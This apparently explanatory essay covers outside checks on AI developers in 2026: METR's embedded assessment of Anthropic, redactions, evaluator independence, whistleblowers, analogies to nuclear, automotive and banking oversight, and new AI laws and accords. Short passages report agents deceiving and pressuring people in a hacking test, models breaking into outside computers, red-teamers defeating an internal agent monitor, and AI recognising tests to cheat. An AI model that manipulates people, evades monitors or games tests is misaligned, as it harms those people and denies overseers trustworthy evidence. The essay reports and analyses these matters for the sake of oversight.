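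In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model couldn't automate research.

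### Is AI speeding up AI development?

In its largest assessment, METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and whether AI was the reason. Faster improvement may leave less time to find the dangers of one model before the next arrives. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

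To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. It compared how fast the scores had risen before and after October 2025:

acceleration = yearly rise since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise before

METR's estimate was about 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of the tasks varied, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other developers do.

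METR also had evidence that it couldn't publish. From all the evidence, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It is less clear how far the gains extend to open-ended work, where success is harder to define and grade.

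The cause is harder to establish than the speed. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes some of the interviews. One researcher said people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

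In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It doesn't contradict the estimate that the company's overall progress had sped up by a factor of two, because someone who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result. Earlier, in July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's public figures on code to estimate that AI had more than doubled its researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and he too was measuring something different from overall progress. A checker needs enough expertise to distinguish these measures, because a company could truthfully publish whichever one suited it.

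### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

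The public wording was accurate if the central estimate was right. But a reader who sees "not yet" twice as fast might imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and would hardly guess 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic can fairly reply that its best estimate was below two, and that it suspected even that was too high. But the public also needed to know how close the estimate was to two, and that the true figure might already be higher than two, and Anthropic didn't disclose either.

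In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The review came out on 5 November, along with the assessment of Anthropic's pace.

Five days later, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could say this without accepting METR's suggestion about the July models. METR's review may have influenced the announcement, but a company about to sell shares also has its own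 reasons to be careful about what it tells investors.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely. It also listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

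Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument for them is still serious, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace could help its rivals do the same, which would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic's profits. But the same redactions would also suit a company that wanted to hide something. Readers know from METR's statement that the redactions affected its evidence, but the statement doesn't help them work out what is missing.

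Redactions seem to have mattered more as METR learned more. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the redactions hadn't affected its conclusions. In the 2026 pilot, METR reported that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise. Jurkovic and colleagues had no redactions. Only the November assessment, for which METR could see much more inside a company, depended heavily on evidence that it couldn't publish. This is probably because evaluators with deeper access find more secrets. So better access may not give the public much more evidence that it can check.

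Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. People who doubt METR can run a repeatable test themselves. Outsiders cannot repeat an analysis of redacted data, but Anthropic could let a second evaluator, with no connection to METR, analyse the same data. If the two agreed, readers would depend less on METR's judgement. This resembles Wheeler's method of checking one compiler with another, and both methods can miss a mistake that the two checkers share.

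Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make structured, standard safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. An accountant can check a company's reported profits against agreed rules, but AI safety has no such rules, so the evaluator's judgement and independence matter more.

### Too close, too small and easy to remove?

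In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges makes three criticisms of METR: it is too close to Anthropic, it is too small, and Anthropic can dismiss it. METR's own disclosures give each criticism some support.

METR doesn't take money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. But the companies give it a significant amount of free access to their models, which METR says it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Under Anthropic's standard, an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part of this standard, apart from the free model access, but much of its work would be impossible if the companies stopped cooperating.

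Staff also move between evaluators and developers. METR disclosed that one member of the team assessing Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. This was a reasonable precaution, but it couldn't remove the temptation for evaluators in general to stay on good terms with a company that might hire them.

METR is much smaller than the company it was assessing. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on the November assessment for eleven weeks. It has since placed six people inside Anthropic and can afford more, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. But more money won't quickly increase the number of people who understand frontier models, especially when developers want to hire the same people.

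The hardest problem is that Anthropic controls what an evaluator can see. METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Halfway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The public had already had trouble judging OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power for safety research, because OpenAI didn't publish the figures. An embedded evaluator could have supplied that kind of figure for Anthropic if the check had gone ahead.

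METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. This can influence METR even if nobody at Anthropic threatens it, because evaluators who want to return next year may soften their criticism, perhaps without noticing. There is some pressure the other way, since Anthropic gains nothing from METR's approval if the public thinks METR approves of everything. But METR can avoid that impression by being critical only some of the time, and the pressure to be critical might be weakest when the stakes for Anthropic are highest.

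Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, complains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that developers have often paid the organisations that review them and hired away their staff. As a remedy, he wants developers to fund a separate nonprofit, which would pay for evaluators' research, salaries and certification. Developers would also disclose the terms of each review, and any experts they lent to evaluators would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules.

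This would help evaluators that depend on developers' fees, and better pay might help all of them keep staff. It would do less for METR, which already refuses the companies' money. METR depends on them for access, so Nguyen also asks for guaranteed access. A grantmaker can't guarantee that, because it can't force a company to grant it.

METR doesn't have that power either. It has said in the past that it never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its reviews can embarrass a developer or inform a government, but Anthropic could still release a model that METR concluded was too dangerous.

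### Other developers and government testers

Nguyen reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has committed to giving evaluators employee-level access and letting them publish without its editorial control and with only limited redactions. OpenAI had already let one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spend three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR hasn't verified this. A METR employee had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March and also found new vulnerabilities.

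Google took part in METR's spring pilot, but Nguyen doesn't list it among the companies that promised employee-level access. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said that it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access and had obtained assessments from outside firms, including Apollo Research. Such testing can show what a finished model does, but it shows less about what happened during training or how the company uses unreleased models.

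Besides METR, Anthropic's evaluators include SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also has a large partnership with Anthropic to help clients use Claude, so it has more to lose than METR by annoying the company. Anthropic's criterion of independence seems to count against choosing Accenture, unless the firm keeps its evaluators well apart from its salespeople.

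The UK AI Security Institute doesn't need developers' fees or donations because the British government funds it. But it began without legal power to demand access to models, and has relied on developers to provide it voluntarily. Governments also have their own interests, since they buy AI and want their countries' companies to succeed, and they can be as secretive as companies. Nguyen says the White House runs a voluntary process for evaluating the hacking abilities of advanced AI but has refused to disclose much about it, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the process is rigorous or fair.

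The British institute published a report about a failure in one of its own hacking tests, in which agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate real people. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude Mythos 5 pressured a volunteer who maintains software on GitHub to approve malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. It could have kept quiet, so the report is some evidence of its honesty, but the incident also shows that independent testers can create risks.

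The patient couldn't learn from any of these checks whether a chatbot gives safe advice about epilepsy medicine. METR's reviews are about catastrophes, SecureBio works on biological threats, and the British institute's test was about hacking. She would need a medical evaluator with similar access. The embedded team at Anthropic doesn't make up for the lack of one.

### Warnings from staff

A developer's employees have two of the five things a checker needs. They understand the models, and they can see records that an outsider might not know to ask for. But they usually own shares in the company, have promised to keep its secrets, and can lose their jobs for speaking out.

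In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention its existence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he thought he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed by the threat to people's shares, that he hadn't known about it, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had Altman's signature on them. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises.

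While those agreements were in force, former employees' silence was almost no evidence that OpenAI was safe, because people with serious complaints had the same reason to say nothing as people with none. In July 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had also included similar promises, and said it wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked companies to make four commitments:

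1. Not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away people's shares.
2. To let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other ways of raising it have failed.

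The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept because the information that shows a danger may also be a trade secret, which is also why Anthropic redacted METR's evidence. An anonymous route to an independent organisation would avoid much of this problem, since an embedded evaluator could investigate an employee's warning without publishing the secret. The evaluator would also learn where to look, which would help a team of six in a company with thousands of staff.

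More employees spoke publicly in 2026. According to the title of Moody's article, growing concern had led some researchers to call for a slowdown by early September, and Nguyen mentions open letters from people in the field. Jacob Coxon warned about OpenAI and Anthropic when he resigned in September. His warning deserves some weight because he knew both companies from the inside, but people who resign aren't a random sample of staff. Others with the same information stayed because they disagreed or had more to lose.

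With a resignation, much as with a redacted assessment, the public hears a conclusion but can't see most of the evidence. But the two can support each other. If former employees and embedded evaluators independently describe the same weakness, it is less likely that a grudge explains the employees' account or that fear of losing access distorted the evaluators'.

### What does a critical report prove?

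Published criticism from outsiders is weaker evidence of a company's honesty if the company could have blocked it. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, four of them critical, and the company vetoes three of the critical ones. The public sees seven reviews, only one of which is critical, and may wrongly conclude that the company tolerates criticism and seldom deserves it.

Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their review subject to this kind of veto. They report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Nobody has shown that Anthropic ever vetoed another METR review, but we can't rule it out from one published review. The pilot had a similar weakness, since a company that disliked its results could have been left out of the report entirely.

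Allowing criticism also counts for less if a careless developer would have allowed it too. Such a developer might well have allowed the October review, which was harsh about Anthropic's evidence but agreed that the risk was low. The November estimate could even have helped Anthropic, which went public two weeks later. Some investors may have been pleased to hear from an independent source that the company was improving its models twice as fast. Allowing METR's criticism of the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" counts for more, because that criticism was about Anthropic's candour and so was less welcome.

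Giving up the veto is better evidence than allowing any single review to be published. Anthropic gave it up before it could know everything the six evaluators would find, and reversing that decision would be embarrassing. A developer with something terrible to hide would have had more reason to keep the veto. But Anthropic kept the right to redact, and in November it redacted the most important evidence.

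Critical reports can also make an open company look worse than a secretive one. Readers know about the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring because Anthropic let evaluators look for them. If readers conclude that a company with no such reports is safer, they reward it for keeping evaluators out.

METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence while agreeing that the catastrophic risks covered by the August report were low. Anthropic hasn't yet had to respond to an embedded evaluator who thinks a profitable model is too dangerous to use. The public would learn much more about the company from that response, especially if Anthropic let the evaluator publish their reasons.

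## Is self-restraint enough without law?

METR can criticise Anthropic in public, but it can't stop the company from releasing a model. How much that matters depends on how companies behave when nobody can force them to be careful. Other hazardous industries have tried voluntary codes, official tests and resident inspectors, and their records are the closest thing to an experiment on this question.

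### A code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade body, then found that Americans trusted chemical companies about as little as they trusted tobacco companies, according to the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*. A few years later the association launched Responsible Care, a code of practice on safety and pollution for all its members. In its early years the programme had no outside auditors and no penalties for members that ignored the code.

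King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the code worked, using data for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register in which US factories have to report their emissions. About 100 companies belonged to the programme and made about 80% of the industry's output, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity because a tonne of one chemical can do far more harm than a tonne of another. Because large plants emit more than small ones, they also compared each company with what was typical for plants of the same size in the same line of business.

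After the programme began, members cut pollution more slowly than non-members. In several calculations from later research on individual plants, members' plants increased their toxicity-weighted air pollution per unit of output by 7 to 9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 6% a year.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses why voluntary schemes disappoint. The dirtiest companies are keen to join because they have the most to gain from looking responsible. Each member then benefits from the industry's better reputation, even if it spends nothing on cleaning up. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

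Responsible Care resembles the promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which also came from an industry under suspicion and carried no penalties. But there are only a few frontier developers, so they can watch one another more easily than hundreds of chemical companies could. However, King and Lenox could expose the laggards only because a 1986 law required every factory to publish its emissions, and no comparable figure exists for how dangerous an AI model is.

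### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

The standard example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). US nuclear companies founded it in 1979, within months of the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. It sends teams of experienced operators, many on loan from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, based on more than 100 interviews, describes how poor safety practices were before the accident and how much INPO improved them. Unplanned reactor shutdowns, a common measure of how well operators run a plant, fell from about seven a year at a typical plant in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. INPO was not solely responsible for this improvement, since the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident.

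INPO had no legal power, but it had several ways to put pressure on companies. Chief executives learned how their plants compared with everyone else's and had to explain poor results to their peers. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), one nuclear executive said "we sink or swim together", because another serious accident anywhere could have shut down the whole industry.

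The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires every reactor operator to contribute if an accident at one plant causes very large losses. Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the things that hold its members to account.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulator, had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) behind it. In the early 1980s the NRC was considering stricter regulation of how companies managed their plants, according to the National Academies. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why this mattered. INPO criticised the plant for years, and its owner did little. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then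 told the owner's board how badly the company had run the plant, and its top executives soon left. INPO's criticism was probably much harder to ignore once the government had closed the plant.

Critics of the arrangement argue that INPO gave the regulator an excuse to do less. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the government watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure.

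AI developers lack most of what made the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) work. When it was founded in 1979, most US electricity companies were regional monopolies, so they could share safety lessons and lend one another staff without losing customers. Wolak and Taylor argue that later changes in the electricity industry created conflicts between safety and a company's finances, like those in banking. AI developers already have such conflicts, since they compete for the same customers and guard their methods from one another. Unlike nuclear plant owners, they also don't have to pay for one another's accidents.

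INPO also keeps its grades confidential, so the public has almost nothing to check, even though INPO may have made them much safer. A similar body for AI could reduce the danger without helping anyone outside the industry decide which developer to trust.

### Volkswagen and Boeing

Legal requirements can fail too, especially when a manufacturer controls the evidence. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with a "defeat device", software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

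Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the difference between the cars' emissions in the lab and on the road by driving them with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, and confessed in 2015 only when regulators threatened not to approve its next models. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties. The law hadn't prevented the fraud, but it let regulators withhold approval that Volkswagen needed.

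An AI model that recognised a test could cheat on it as Volkswagen's cars did, even if its developer never intended this, and the deception would be harder to discover. The West Virginia researchers could test a Volkswagen on the road, but outsiders can't run a similar check on a model that a developer uses only internally.

Boeing had more control over its own approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the company's employees certify much of the 737 MAX on its behalf. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The software was originally limited to moving part of the tail by 0.6 degrees. Boeing raised that limit to 2.5 degrees during development, and some of the FAA's engineers didn't know. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the aircraft crashed after faulty sensor readings set off the software, killing 346 people.

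The FAA had a sensible reason to delegate to Boeing, whose engineers knew the aircraft best. That reason applies even more to AI. The FAA had decades of standards and experienced engineers who might have caught the problem, but a new AI regulator would have little of either and would probably delegate more.

The FAA also had the power to ground the MAX, and did so for 20 months. The US government has no comparable general power over unsafe AI models, although the Commerce Department briefly restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026.

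### Supervisors inside banks

Amodei's September essay cites banking as a precedent for placing evaluators inside AI companies. US bank supervisors work full-time at the largest banks, can demand almost any record, and can order a bank to change what it does. They still risk *capture*, where they come to see things as the bank does or avoid upsetting it.

In 2014 Carmen Segarra, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, released recordings she had secretly made of colleagues discussing how to handle Goldman Sachs. Many listeners thought her colleagues sounded deferential to the bank. Segarra said the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

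Supervisors can also see a problem and do too little about it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix its problems.

Yet these bank supervisors had agreed-upon rules to apply, such as a legal minimum for a bank's capital, and the power to enforce them. METR's staff have neither, so comparing them to bank supervisors makes their position seem stronger than it is.

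### Why should the public have to judge companies at all?

In *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021), a researcher at Lancaster University and another at IBM argue that most work on trust in AI starts from the wrong person. It imagines a user who examines a particular system, forms a view of its ability, benevolence and integrity, decides whether to accept the risk, and then uses it or doesn't. Knowles and Richards think ordinary members of the public get stuck at every stage:

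- They can't assess the many systems that affect them, and often don't know that AI is involved.
- They can't decide whether a risk is acceptable if they don't know what it is.
- They can rarely refuse. An AI system might sort their job application whether they like it or not, so their distrust doesn't cost its developer any business.

People face the same difficulty with medicines and aircraft. They trust a wider system to set rules and punish those who break them, rather than studying each manufacturer themselves. Knowles and Richards call the equivalent for AI "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the whole system for setting and enforcing developers' obligations. They draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens to explain what such a system needs. Its rules lose their legitimacy if people see offenders go unpunished. Its officials need real power, but others in the system must be able to check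 it so that the public doesn't have to rely on the officials' goodwill.

Knowles and Richards therefore want developers to keep records that outside auditors can examine. The public wouldn't have to read the records, as long as it could see that competent people did and that any faults they found had consequences.

The argument predates ChatGPT, and part of it applies less well to chatbots. A patient who asks a chatbot about her epilepsy medicine knows she is using AI and can switch to another chatbot. But she has no good way to tell which one is safest, so her ability to switch puts little pressure on developers to be careful.

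A more serious worry is that a regulatory system can appear to work when it doesn't. Many people wrongly trusted the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX. Visible enforcement warrants trust only if the regulator would really notice a dangerous product and act. Knowles and Richards rely on social theory to claim that enforcement would earn the public's trust, but their case that individuals can't check AI systems themselves is strong whether or not that claim is true.

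If they are right, the patient needs someone with legal power to check a developer's conduct for her, and she doesn't need to know whether its motives are good.

Karpf reaches a similar conclusion from the companies' side. He believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. He expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. As for embedded evaluators, he argues that banks have embedded supervisors only because the government requires them, and that monitoring doesn't work without the threat of severe fines.

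Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for those jobs. If evaluators earn as much as Anthropic's staff, he says, the money will probably come from the company's investors. He compares the result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

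The comparison with Andersen is too harsh on METR. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting, while METR takes no money from AI companies. But his point about salaries would also apply to a government agency, which would struggle to match what developers pay.

Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei wrote, had already called in June for compulsory testing and government power to block dangerous models. Karpf could still reply that companies shouldn't design the rules. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could do much more with the powers it already has.

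### The case against relying on law

Amodei's June essay compares the pace of legislators to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A company can change its own rules in an afternoon, but legislation can take years. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could first fine the developer of a general-purpose model in August 2026, by which time the technology had changed greatly.

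The essay also explains why a faster legislature might still make mistakes. Regulators often lack the information to weigh risks against each other. By the time a technology's effects are clear, it may be too widespread to control, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Laws written too early may demand useless paperwork and miss the real danger. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to require AI audits, but lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

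Rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. The Cato Institute's article describes how the chemical company DuPont supported regulations that raised its rivals' costs. An AI law can spare small companies by applying only above a certain revenue, but challengers above that threshold can still spend a much larger share of their revenue on compliance than the leader does. If complying costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $100 billion.

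Finally, US law doesn't bind Chinese developers, so a strict law might let them take the lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from the outputs of US models and may steal their methods. This is probably true of Chinese companies that follow closely behind, but the argument is weaker for one that makes its own breakthroughs.

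These objections are better arguments for careful laws than for none. A regulator that lacks information can require companies to provide it, and a law can set goals while leaving the technical details to an agency that can update them. Companies can write voluntary rules quickly, but they can also drop them quickly, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. The objection about foreign rivals is the hardest to answer with domestic law, though it applies just as much to voluntary restraint.

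### What binds developers in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn more than $500 million a year. The title of a Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), summarizes the law's approach. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to verify it.

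A company covered by these duties must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, which the 2023 White House commitments didn't require. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

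New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act goes further for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can demand information, examine a model itself and, if necessary, order its developer to withdraw it from the European market.

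| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
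| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff who work on serious risks, plus an anonymous internal channel | None specific to this law | The EU's general whistleblower law |

SB 53 turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, since a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. But the developer still writes the framework, and vague wording is hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework.

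California's fines are also tiny for companies of this size. A rational company that cared only about money would break a rule whenever

gain from breaking it > chance of getting caught × fine

Suppose a developer could gain $50 million by skipping a safety test. A $1 million fine under SB 53 wouldn't deter it, even if the state caught it every time. If its turnover were $100 billion, the EU could fine it up to $3 billion, enough to deter it even with a 1 in 50 chance of getting caught. SB 53 may still work through embarrassment and lawsuits.

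Careless developers would obey a strong law too, so the public would learn less about each company's character from its conduct, but would also need that information less.

The patient gets little protection from any of these rules on frontier models. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Bad advice about one prescription falls far below that threshold. She depends mainly on ordinary liability law, which might compensate her or her family after the harm.

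### Morally binding

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They promised four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
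2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Under the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company is to "partner with" an outside auditor, so a company can choose its auditor. The auditor reports to the company's board.

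Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the New York Times published a critical report about OpenAI on the same day. According to the report, executives had dismissed internal warnings months before OpenAI's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. The second and fourth layers might have helped if the internal team and the board had been willing to confront those executives. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

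The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

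Both documents have some value. If a company breaks a public promise, journalists and employees can quote the promise, and the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a false claim to customers as deception. But both documents resemble Responsible Care in its early years more than INPO, which was backed by insurers and a regulator.

### What Congress could add

Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, but usually in exchange for overriding state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), but House Democrats rejected it within hours. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would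 let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators wanted to give developers a legal duty of care and the government the power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Neither draft had become law by December.

Amodei's November essay proposed five principles for a federal law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter, summarises what each would require of companies at or near the frontier:

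- *Risk assessment* whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, as well as at release.
- *Testing and auditing* by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block both releases and internal training.
- *Embedded evaluators* with access like an employee's, on the model of bank supervisors.
- *A speed limit*, meaning a wait before a much more capable model can help improve its successor.
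- *Pacing*, under which a developer couldn't train or deploy a model above certain levels of capability until safety and security had kept up.

The speed limit shows how far self-restraint goes without law. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic voluntarily adopted one of 14, less than a quarter of what its own chief executive recommends. This needn't be hypocrisy, because if Anthropic alone waited 75 days, its rivals could gain up to 75 days on it. A law requiring every developer to wait would let a careful company wait longer without falling behind the others.

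Amodei also rejects the idea that liability would be enough without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, he argues, so fear of lawsuits won't make it careful enough.

Vinh Nguyen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, proposes a self-regulatory organisation authorised by Congress. It would write standards for developers, certify and fund evaluators, respond to incidents and enforce the rules. The Commerce Department would be in charge on the government's side. US stockbrokers already have a similar body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine them or expel them from the business. A government agency oversees it.

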